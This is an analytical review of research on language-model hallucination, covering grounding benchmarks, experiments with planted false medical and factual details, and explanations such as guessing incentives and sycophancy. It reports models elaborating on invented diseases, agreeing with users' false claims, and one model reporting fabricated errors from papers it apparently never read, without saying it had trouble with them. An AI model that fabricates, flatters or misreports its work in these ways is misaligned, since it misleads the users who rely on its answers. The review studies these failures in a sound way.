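Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark has 1,719 tasks, about half of them private so that developers can't train on them. Each task consists of a document, an instruction to use only that document, and a request, such as to answer a question or write a summary. The documents come from finance, medicine, law, retail and technology, and average about 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000. Paid writers wrote the requests and avoided any that called for creative writing, mathematics or expert knowledge.

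In the benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues, an answer must pass two checks, one for eligibility and one for grounding. It is eligible only if it addresses the user's request. Without this check, a model could score well by being vague, for example by telling a user who asks why revenue fell in the third quarter only that the company "faced challenges". An answer is grounded only if the document supports every claim that needs support, so one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. Because models tend to favour their own writing, the benchmark averages scores from several judge models.

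*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the tasks but changed the judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. It also added other tests, including one where models answer factual questions from memory. The table shows scores from December 2025.

| Model | Grounded in the document (%) | Correct from memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
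| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

The developers' newer models aren't necessarily better at keeping to a document. Gemini 3 Pro answered 13 percentage points more questions from memory than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored 5 points lower on grounding. GPT-5.1 scored 20 points lower on grounding than GPT-5. A model that is good at answering from memory isn't necessarily good at grounding either, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had opposite strengths on the two.

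Absolute scores on the leaderboard are less informative than they seem because the judges make many errors. Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 answers with human labels, and the counts here are calculated from their accuracy figures. Of 68 ungrounded answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and GPT-5 caught 46. Of 252 grounded answers, Gemini wrongly failed 42 and GPT-5 wrongly failed 69. If the judges made errors at these rates on the leaderboard, a model that never strayed from the document would score about 78%, and a model that strayed in every answer would score about 42%.

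Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74% is therefore close to the highest score these judges would be likely to give, and it doesn't mean that a quarter of its answers were ungrounded. o3's score is below the expected minimum. Either many of its answers failed the eligibility check, or the judges' error rates on its answers differ from those in the small test set. The top four models in the table come from the two companies that made the judges. The judges may favour models from their own companies, or those models may simply be better, but GPT-5.1's low score is hard to reconcile with strong favouritism.

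### Vectara's summarization leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has published a hallucination leaderboard since 2023. Every model summarizes the same private set of articles. A small trained checker, HHEM, scores each summary against its article from 0 to 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinated, and the leaderboard reports each model's share of them. Vectara later introduced a larger, harder set of articles.

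Because a single small model makes every judgement, the results are easy to update and consistent across the models tested. They also reflect all of the judge's blind spots, and the published rate is an observed rate as defined in the formula above. Vectara's researchers have since built a second leaderboard in response to the limits of such detectors. It uses a large model as the judge, gives it human-labelled hallucinations as examples, and covers question answering and data description as well as summarization.

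### HalluHard

FACTS Grounding and Vectara both supply the document, whereas HalluHard requires the model to name its own sources. Its 950 opening questions cover law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions until the conversation has three turns. In programming, a language model with web search judges each answer as a whole and fails it if the code relies on an invented package or function. In the other three subjects, the judge examines individual claims and their citations.

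The judge searches for the cited work, downloads full web pages and PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages. It then checks whether the reference exists with the right details and whether the source supports what the model wrote. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check, and the score is the share of claims that are hallucinated.

One of Fan and colleagues' examples shows why the full text matters, because looking up the reference alone would not reveal the error. A model described SimpleQA, a real set of test questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge" and gave the correct reference, but the SimpleQA paper emphasizes that the answers should not change over time.

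The judge agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE and 92.5% between the two annotators. These figures come from roughly 120 claims in ten answers about research, so they provide little information about the judge's accuracy in law or medicine.

Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, averaged over the four subjects, was 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. Web search lowered the rate for GPT-5.2 in thinking mode from 53.8% to 38.2%. Gemini 3 Pro, tested only without search, had a rate of 61.9%. Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions.

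| Model | Wrong reference (%) | Source doesn't support the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Search nearly eliminated wrong references, but it did much less to prevent errors about what the references contain. One likely reason is that the models couldn't open PDFs, the format of many research papers. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT cited more papers, which may explain much of the gap between them.

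These rates are much higher than some that developers publish. According to OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5 models, which Fan and colleagues cite, the hallucination rate on a test called LongFact can be as low as about 1% without web search. On HalluHard, GPT-5's rate was 71.8%, or 64.8% in its thinking mode. LongFact's questions cover well-documented topics, and the model doesn't have to say where each statement comes from. HalluHard covers narrower material, and a true statement counts as a failure if the model attaches the wrong source to it. GPT-5's citations from memory therefore deserve very little trust, but its HalluHard scores don't mean that two thirds of what it writes is false.

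In the three subjects that required citations, models did worse as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first answer reappeared in later answers. A model's earlier replies are part of its context, so it can draw on an invented reference just as it draws on a document from the user.

A smaller experiment asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others made up. Models tended to decline questions about the made-up items and guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile. If so, models may be more likely to invent details about a minor historical firm than about a fictional one.

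### RIKER

A benchmark can avoid the errors of language-model judges if its designers know every fact in the documents beforehand. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) takes this approach with a method called RIKER. A program fills a database with invented entities and facts, then uses fixed templates to turn the records into documents. The questions and correct answers come from the same database, so a simple program can score the responses. Since the documents are new, models can't have seen them in training.

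Some questions ask for a fact in one document, and others require the model to combine several documents. A third group asks for information the documents don't contain, either because the entity doesn't exist or because one document lacks a particular entry. Asking for the address of M. Delorme's works when the note gives none would be an example of a missing entry. Any specific answer to a question in this third group is an invention, and Roig calls the share of these questions that a model gets wrong its fabrication rate.

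Roig tested 35 models with downloadable weights, processing about 172 billion tokens in total. With 32,000 tokens of documents (perhaps 24,000 English words), GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate, 1.19%, while the median model's rate was about 25%. The 1.19% is a best case because Roig picked the most favourable result from several settings and types of hardware. At the setting where GLM 4.5 gave the most correct answers overall, its rate was 1.88%.

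Error rates usually rose with document length. Only five of the 26 models tested at 128,000 tokens stayed below 10%, and none of the 11 tested at 200,000 did. The best at that length, Qwen3 Next 80B, rose only from 7% to 10%, while GLM 4.6 rose from 7% to 70%. GLM 4.5 and several other strong models weren't in the longest test because they don't accept texts of that length, which may partly explain why no model stayed below 10%.

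Roig also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. People who want factual answers often set it to zero. In 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, a higher temperature produced fewer fabrications, so the usual advice was no better than chance at reducing them.

Finding facts and resisting fabrication are separate abilities, which is the most useful result for the study of embellishment. The four models tested had 32,000 tokens of documents to work with.

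| Model | Correct when the fact was there (%) | Fabricated when it wasn't (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 97 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97 | 29 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90 | 53 |

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts, but the Llama model invented answers nine times as often. A model can find a fact by matching a question to a passage, but to avoid inventing one it has to notice that nothing matches and decline to answer. A model that always gives a specific answer could therefore get every answerable question right and every unanswerable one wrong. The two abilities are somewhat related, since the smallest models were bad at both, but a test that contains only answerable questions can't measure the second. A company that chose Llama 4 Maverick because it found 97% of the facts in a trial wouldn't know from that trial how the model responds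 when the files don't contain the answer.

RIKER's documents are made from templates, so they are more regular than real ones, and Roig did not test the leading closed models. RIKER also scores only direct answers to direct questions. A model that correctly declines to give Delorme's address when asked might still make one up while expanding a paragraph about him, because nothing in that request points to the missing address.

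### Requests to confirm and extend a text

None of these four benchmarks tests the request in the rivets example, "Is this right? Please expand." In FACTS Grounding the model is told to use only the document, in Vectara's benchmark it writes a summary, in HalluHard it answers an open question, and in RIKER it looks for particular facts. Related tests come closer by giving the model a passage that conflicts with what it learned in training, as FaithEval does, or a question with a false premise, but they don't require it to confirm a text and add to it.

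Existing scoring methods would also handle such a request poorly. An ordinary grounding check that uses the user's note as its source would pass "Yes, M. Delorme supplied the rivets", even though the model may have no independent evidence for the "yes". A checker that searched the web would probably find nothing about Delorme, and HalluHard's method would then penalize the model for the missing citation whether it had restated a family story or invented a factory.

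Fan and colleagues object that tests of whether an answer is grounded in a supplied document partly measure whether the model obeys the instruction to use only that document. A request to expand a text contains no such instruction, so a fair score would need separate checks on whether the answer identifies what comes from the user's text, whether independent evidence supports the added details, and whether the model claims to have confirmed something it could not check.

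## Experiments with false details planted in the user's text

To test how a model handles a falsehood, researchers can insert a detail they know to be false into an ordinary document, give the model a normal task involving that document, and record what happens to the detail in the answer.

Suppose a researcher adds "Workers closed the rivets by the Brandec process" to the note about the Eiffel Tower, having made up the process and checked that nothing else has that name. A model that has to expand the note can treat the sentence in four ways:

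- It flags the sentence, for instance by writing that it can find no record of a Brandec process.
- It ignores the sentence and expands the rest.
- It repeats the sentence without comment.
- It elaborates, for instance by writing that an engineer in Turin developed the process in the 1870s.

When a model elaborates on a planted false detail, there is little doubt that the elaboration is embellishment, because no source could support it. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, test models with 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which deliberately name something that doesn't exist. Any substantive elaboration on those things is therefore unsupported.

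A summarization benchmark would miss much of this behaviour. A summary that repeats the note's mention of the Brandec process counts as faithful, and the model has little reason to explain the process when summarizing. Planting false details also lets researchers measure how often a model accepts a false claim. That rate, together with how often the model accepts true claims, determines how strongly its "yes" indicates that a claim is true.

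How a model can catch a planted detail depends on the kind of detail. To catch an invented term, the model has to recognize that it has learned nothing about the term. To catch false advice about a real illness, it has to compare the advice with what it learned in training. If the detail conflicts with another line of the same document, the model can catch it just by reading the document carefully.

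### Invented diseases and tests

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 simulated patient cases, each containing one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Physicians validated the cases, and each came in a short and a long version with the same medical content. The researchers tested six models with default settings, with a cautionary prompt, and at temperature zero, which produced 5,400 answers, or 300 for each model in each condition. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail, but not if it ignored the detail without comment.

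The planted items included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". According to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* (2025), one answer described the fictitious Helkand Disease as a genetic disorder "characterized by intestinal malabsorption and diarrhea". Another described Casper-Lew Syndrome, also fictitious, as "a rare neurological condition" with fever, neck stiffness and headaches. Those symptoms are typical of meningitis, so a doctor would recognize them and might well accept the invented name.

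| Condition | Average of six models | GPT-4o, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 66% | 53% |
| Cautionary prompt | 44% | 23% |

Without the caution, the models elaborated on about 50% to 82% of the fabrications. The caution helped GPT-4o most. The other five models averaged about 69% without it and 48% with it.

Setting the temperature to zero brought no significant improvement. At zero, a model always picks the most probable next token, so if a definition is the most probable continuation after the name of a syndrome, the model will produce one every time. Roig's tests with missing facts also gave no reason to expect low temperatures to help. Short cases had slightly higher odds of a hallucination than long ones, perhaps because an unfamiliar term stands out more in a short text and attracts more comment.

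*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, classes this test among those that don't mimic real-world use, citing "Intentional Misrepresentation". Doctors don't normally make up diseases. Omar, quoted in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, replies in effect that the errors may be intentional or accidental. A dictation error or a diagnosis that a patient half remembers, for example, could also put a nonexistent term in the text. The objection does limit how far the 66% applies, because it is the rate of elaboration only when a text contains a nonexistent term. If one case in a thousand contained such a term, models with that rate would elaborate on a fiction in fewer than one case in a thousand.

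In *New Model, Old Risks*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-5. It adopted or elaborated on the fabrication in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. Adding a single cautionary prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, which would be 23 answers out of 300 and is much lower than GPT-4o's rate with a warning.

A caution adds no medical knowledge, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of GPT-5's failures. The model may already have been able to treat the term as doubtful but not done so by default. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports similar behavior in models that complied with illogical medical requests even when they had the knowledge to identify the flaw. Alternatively, the caution may have made GPT-5 wary of every unusual term, including real ones. The results fit both explanations because every case contained a fabrication and the researchers scored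 only what the model did with it.

### False advice in discharge notes

Another study by Omar's group, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, used false advice about real conditions instead of invented terms. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie* describes three kinds of material: real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 clinical scenarios written by physicians. One altered note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms", and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance.

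Accounts of the study's size conflict. Mount Sinai, where most of the team works, reports nine models and more than a million prompts. The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, and these figures are probably better because they come from the journal's own publisher. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* explains part of the reason for the large number of prompts: each text appeared once in neutral wording and ten more times with a named logical fallacy. If all 20 models received every version, there were about 15,000 different texts.

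Models failed to challenge about 46% of the false claims in clinical language and about 9% of those in casual language, according to Particle.news' *Lancet Study Finds Popular Chatbots Endorse Harmful Medical Myths When Phrased Clinically*. The site attributes the gap to the clinical phrasing, which may be right, but the material differed in more than style. People have debunked common myths in print, and those rebuttals are probably in the models' training data. A recommendation newly invented by a researcher has no rebuttal, and in a discharge note it appears among correct advice. Putting the same false claim into both kinds of text would separate these explanations.

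The comparison of fallacies is better controlled because only the argument around the claim changes. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that most fallacies made models less likely to accept the claim, but that appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments made them more likely to. A bad argument may well act as a warning sign, but a false line in a discharge note comes without any argument.

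GPT-4o was the least susceptible of the 20 models, and models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones. GPT-4o also did best among the six models tested with invented terms, but it still failed in 53% of cases, so its rank is little indication of how far a user can rely on it.

### An expert who doesn't exist

*The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (Baxi, 2025) introduces the false detail in the middle of a conversation, whereas the medical experiments include it in a document. The tested model answers five questions about a textbook concept, such as natural selection, from an interviewer that is also a language model. The first three questions ask for the central idea, an example and a verifiable detail. The fourth cites a nonexistent expert, such as "Professor Eleanor Vance at Cambridge", and asks the model to evaluate her thesis. The fifth follows up on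 the answer. Baxi ran this test with nine models, eight concepts and five lengths of reference text, from the full passage to none, for a total of 360 conversations. Three judge models scored every answer for factual accuracy from 0 to 1.

Of the answers about the fictitious expert, Professor Vance, 18% scored below 0.5, a far lower rate than for invented diseases. The share of answers that accepted the professor as real may be well over 18%, because the judges scored all the factual claims in an answer together. An answer that treated Vance as real could still score above 0.5 if it was otherwise right about natural selection.

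Baxi concludes that a model's ability to reject fabrications strongly predicts its overall robustness. The reported correlation is −0.82, and its sign points the other way: models that gave more accurate answers about the fictitious expert had lower robustness scores. The formula for the score helps to explain this:

CI = (HOC × CRI) / (FAR′ + 1 − SAS′)

HOC is the largest share of the reference text that Baxi could remove while the model's accuracy stayed at 0.70 or more. CRI measures how coherent and relevant the answers are across all lengths of text, and SAS′ measures the same for answers that are at least minimally factual. FAR′ is the accuracy of the less coherent answers. It is in the denominator, so a more accurate model gets a lower score.

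For GPT-5 the calculation is 0.690 / (0.982 + 0.310) = 0.534, and Baxi labels the model "brittle". If its FAR′ had been 0.831, the value for OpenAI's smaller o4-mini, GPT-5 would have scored 0.605 and passed the 0.60 threshold for "robust". A model that declines to evaluate an imaginary professor's thesis may also lose marks for not doing what the prompt asked.

Baxi also used the same data to count answers that were fluent and relevant but inaccurate, a simpler measure that is more useful for studying embellishment. The models that the test ranks as fragile gave the fewest of these answers. Such answers made up 14% of the total for o4-mini, which had the highest robustness score, 4% for GPT-5, and 1.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest score.

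### A request to find planted errors

In all of these experiments the model has to notice for itself that something is wrong. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) instead asked a model outright to find planted errors. They had put three errors into each of 150 academic papers on supply chains and medicine: a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "robust" changed to "fragile") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain"). Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had to fetch 60 of these papers from the web and list their errors.

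| Set-up | Papers | Planted errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| One batch of 7, one of 3 | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Six batches of 8 | 48 | 144 | 4 (3%) |

In the last set-up, the model returned a table of errors that were in none of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster". It supplied a page number, the supposed original wording and an explanation for each, and didn't report that it had trouble with the papers. The invented errors resemble the phrases that were actually planted, which Parekh and colleagues take as a sign that the model inferred what sort of answer they expected. The request itself may have suggested the style, since it asked the model to look for absurd insertions.

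Parekh and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in errors found to the amount of material, but they acknowledge that the model may have failed to download the papers. Their batch sizes make a download failure look more likely. The model found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven supply-chain papers, but never more than two of 24 in a batch of eight papers. One extra paper is unlikely to have caused such a drop. Failed downloads would explain it, and so might the accumulation of earlier batches if they all ran in one conversation. At least some of the text may have reached the model, since it reported "disco dance" in a paper that contained "volcano dance".

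If the downloads did fail, the experiment mostly shows how one model reported on documents it hadn't read. Anyone who pastes a link into a chatbot and asks for comments can get such a report without knowing it. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one model on a free plan, with one scored run of each set-up. A reported error is a claim that certain words appear in a certain document, so users can check it with an ordinary text search, which would have ruled out every invented finding in this experiment.

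### Direct questions about an invented world

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) found almost none of these failures. The source text was the *Book of Veyra*, a catalogue of 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures. A program generated it from fixed tables, so no model can have learned its contents in training. Five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two sizes of the open model Qwen) answered questions about extracts of roughly 2,000 to 512,000 tokens in four layouts. Only Sonnet and Gemini could take the two longest extracts.

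Some questions contained a false premise, such as "The star of Flasb is 500 thousand kilometers wide. Is that right?" when the text gives 412 thousand. Others asked for a fact that the text never states about the thing in question. The models did not invent an answer to any of the 5,760 questions about absent facts. They agreed with a false premise in 19 answers across the whole experiment, at most about one in 300. The highest rate was 5 of 60 answers (8.3%), for one Qwen model with one layout and length.

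The 5,760 answers carry less information than their number suggests, because they come from about 120 different questions that Eliav repeated across models, layouts and runs. A score of zero could also come from a model that declines everything. Eliav points out that the score doesn't distinguish such a model from one that checked the text and found nothing, since both give the same answer.

With long extracts, many answers did look like giving up. Claude Haiku answered all of the false-premise questions at 2,000 tokens but declined 90% of them at 128,000. Sonnet's refusal rate rose from 15% with the shortest extract to 79% with the longest, where Gemini's was only 25%. Difficulty in finding facts doesn't fully explain these refusals. At 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the plain factual questions correctly, such as one about a star's name, yet Haiku declined 70% of the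 questions with a false premise, such as a wrong width.

The result is much harder to explain away for short extracts. At 2,000 tokens, the models found nearly every fact present, rarely declined a false-premise question (except Sonnet, which declined 15%), and still invented nothing.

### Why the results differ

The rates run from zero to 82%, and the experiments differ in several respects at once.

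| Experiment | What was false or missing | Could the text settle it? | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues | An invented medical term | No | Respond to a clinical case | 66% elaborated |
| Baxi | An invented expert | No | Evaluate the expert's thesis | 18% mostly inaccurate |
| Eliav, false premise | A wrong number | Yes | "Is that right?" | At most 8.3% agreed |
| Eliav, absent fact | A fact that the text lacks | Yes | Give the fact | None invented one |

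The most obvious difference is whether the model can check the detail. The text gives the width of Flasb's star, so a model only has to compare two numbers, but nothing in a patient's case contradicts Casper-Lew Syndrome. To doubt the syndrome, a model has to treat its lack of information as evidence against it. That is risky in medicine because thousands of rare diseases may each appear only once or twice in the training data.

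The wording also matters, because "Is that right?" directs the model to the doubtful item and makes "no" an ordinary answer. In a clinical case, the user presents the syndrome as settled and asks about something else. Fan and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because models tended to decline when asked short, direct questions about artworks and papers that didn't exist. A question about one number also needs only a number in reply, whereas a clinical assessment or thesis evaluation needs several sentences, and the model can invent details in each sentence about a fictitious thing.

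The models also differ in age. Those in the test of invented diseases date from 2025 or earlier, while at least two of Eliav's are from 2026, so progress may explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, since GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o under default settings. A direct question about a checkable text doesn't guarantee a good result either. In RIKER, which asks for missing facts in much the same way, the median model invented an answer about a quarter of the time.

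An experiment could separate these causes by changing one at a time. The note about the Eiffel Tower could mention the Brandec process with or without a sentence that contradicts it, and the user could ask either whether the process existed or for an expansion of the note. Of the four combinations, asking for an expansion of the note without the contradiction is closest to what people do when they ask a chatbot to develop a text. Existing results also give the most reason to expect embellishment in that case.

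### Warnings and their cost

Cautionary prompts are easy to add and appeared to help in the medical experiments. The caution for the invented diseases told models to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty instead of speculating, so it is unclear which instruction helped. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in a different medical task, brief safety reminders lowered the share of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, with an improvement in 19 of 20 models. But Peters and Chin-Yee's instruction to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralized summaries more common.

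A low rate of elaboration after a warning can mean two different things. In a hypothetical example, a model is given 100 false details and 100 true but obscure ones.

| Prompt | False details accepted | True details accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caution | 60 | 90 | 1.5 |
| Caution that improves discrimination | 10 | 80 | 8 |
| Caution that causes general suspicion | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |

Both cautions would get the same excellent score in an experiment that plants only false details. But under general suspicion, the model's acceptance of a detail is no better evidence that it is true than it was without a caution, since true details are still only one and a half times as likely as false ones to be accepted. The user also loses most of the correct confirmations and has to look up 85 true details that the model questioned. GPT-5's drop from 65% to 7.67% could reflect either kind of caution,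 or a mixture of the two.

There is little direct evidence about warnings that are too strong. The nearest case is one of the supply-chain papers that Gemini examined on its own. When asked to find planted errors, Gemini reported six that the researchers hadn't planted and missed the three they had planted. Some of the six may have been real mistakes in the original paper. Parekh and colleagues didn't check, but they cite earlier work in which reviewers judged most such unplanted findings to be genuine errors. The refusals in Eliav's study arose from long texts, not warnings, but they show the same drawback, because a model that answers "insufficient information" leaves a falsehood uncorrected even though it doesn't agree with it.

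Researchers can measure whether a caution also makes the model doubt true details by pairing every planted falsehood with an equally obscure true detail. For the note about the tower, they could pair the false Brandec process with the ironworks at Pompey, which did supply most of the wrought iron. A useful caution would lead the model to question the process but still confirm the ironworks.

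## Why agreement brings additions: explanations and their tests

GPT-5 improved after a short warning, so ignorance can't be the whole reason models go along with a false detail and build on it. Four other explanations apply when a user asks a chatbot to confirm and expand a text, and they lead to different predictions about the note on M. Delorme and his rivets.

| Explanation | Why a model would accept Delorme and add to his story | What should change the result |
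|---|---|---|
| Rewarded guessing | A specific answer scores better than a gap | Penalties for false details, or better checking |
| Learned approval | Raters preferred answers that agreed with the user | Whether the claim is the user's own, and perhaps whether the user will see the reply |
| Updating on context | The model treats any statement in the prompt as information | How reliable the source seems, whoever it is |
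| Official appearance | The text looks like a company record | The format and the number of figures, even if every figure is false |

More than one of these can be true, and some of them may explain agreement without explaining the additions.

### Guessing pays

An exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one rewards guessing. Most tests of language models work this way, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI.

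Their argument starts with pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a vast collection of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so a model can't work out a birthday it has never seen. It still learns to put a date after "was born on". The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how many are missing from the data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and colleagues use it to prove a lower bound on the error rate in a simplified setting. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the data repeat capitals many times, but the address of a small ironworks is much more like a birthday.

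Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the usual scoring discourages this. Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right, and L the number of points it loses for a wrong one. The expected scores are:

answering: p − (1 − p) × L

abstaining: 0

Answering raises the expected score when p, the probability of being right, is greater than L / (1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. A penalty of 1 point raises the threshold to 50%, 3 points to 75%, and 9 points to 90%.

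An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its grading instructions suggested that an admission of ignorance might score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. Such scoring can rank a model above one that a cautious user would prefer. On the question set SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

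Kalai and colleagues also gave four leading models from 2025 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with the scoring rule written into each prompt. The models abstained more when the rule set larger penalties for errors, so incentives do affect their behavior. But under rules equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. Their estimates of their own accuracy may be wrong, or a habit of guessing may persist despite the instruction. The researchers did not train one model with error penalties and another without, so they have shown that the incentive exists but not how much invention it causes.

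An exam question has one answer, whereas a request to expand a note leaves room for any number of details. The argument can be extended to this case. The extension here is an illustration with invented numbers, not part of Kalai and colleagues' analysis. Suppose that a detail earns g points for making a reply look fuller, whether or not it is true. It is true with probability q. If it is false, a rater catches it with probability d and deducts c points. Adding the detail pays when:

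g > (1 − q) × d × c

With g = 1, q = 0.3, d = 0.1 and c = 5, the expected penalty is 0.35 points. The detail is probably false, but it still gains 0.65 points on average. Even a detail certain to be false would gain 1 point and lose only 0.5 on average. The rater would have to catch about 29% of false details before adding a detail with q = 0.3 stopped raising the expected score.

Weak checking does more harm here than in the exam, where a wrong answer earns nothing. The harm should be greatest for details that are hardest to check, such as the location of Delorme's works. The calculation assumes that raters reward detail for its own sake, which Kalai and colleagues did not test.

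This argument doesn't depend on what the user believes, so it can explain why a model would name a town instead of leaving a gap, but not why the model would agree with the user about Delorme in the first place.

### How strongly raters prefer agreement

The usual explanation for why models side with the user is that people reward it. The best-known evidence is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), which found sycophancy in all five AI assistants it tested. Both people and the scoring models that stand in for them during training tended to give higher ratings to answers that affirmed the user.

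*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measures how strong this preference is in three large collections of human comparisons. HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' choices of the more helpful answer, Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user's claim, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation.

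| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable (%) | Equally agreeable (%) | Less agreeable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a true fact. When the user was wrong, results differed between collections. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer had a 23-percentage-point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment.

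These figures weaken the idea that raters simply like hearing that they are right. They don't rule out an effect on models, because reinforcement learning can amplify a small, consistent advantage. Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed such growth in an experiment with an automatic judge, though they did not train a model on the three collections. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, and had another model write the grading instructions. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained two copies of a small Llama model, one with a judge that favoured the value and one with a judge that favoured its opposite.

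After 10 training steps, the first group of copies agreed inappropriately only 0.34 percentage points more often than the second. After 1,000 steps the gap was 2.95 points (39.88% against 36.93%), still modest given that the researchers chose the values for their likely effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

### Who makes the claim and who reads the answer

If models agree to win approval, a claim should sway them more when it comes from the user than when it comes from another source. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this with two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They started with multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly, then added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. They attributed the endorsement to sources including the user, an acquaintance, a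 professor and a textbook. In one version, it came from a lookup tool that the model had called.

All of these sources drew models towards the wrong option, and the credible ones did this much more often than the user. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record, with records ranging from 20% to 90% correct. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The user still had some extra influence, since models followed the user's unsupported opinion more often than an acquaintance's.

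In a second experiment, Shapira and colleagues varied the audience. They told models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases, they told models that the score depended only on correctness. The user's mistaken belief changed the answers by about the same amount either way. To check that models had processed the information about the audience, they added a small game in which the best move depended on who would read the reply.

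This is good evidence against the idea that a model tailors its answer to please its reader, but weaker evidence against preference training as the origin of the behaviour. Training could instil a habit of agreeing with users that persists when no user is reading, and the experiment would give the same result.

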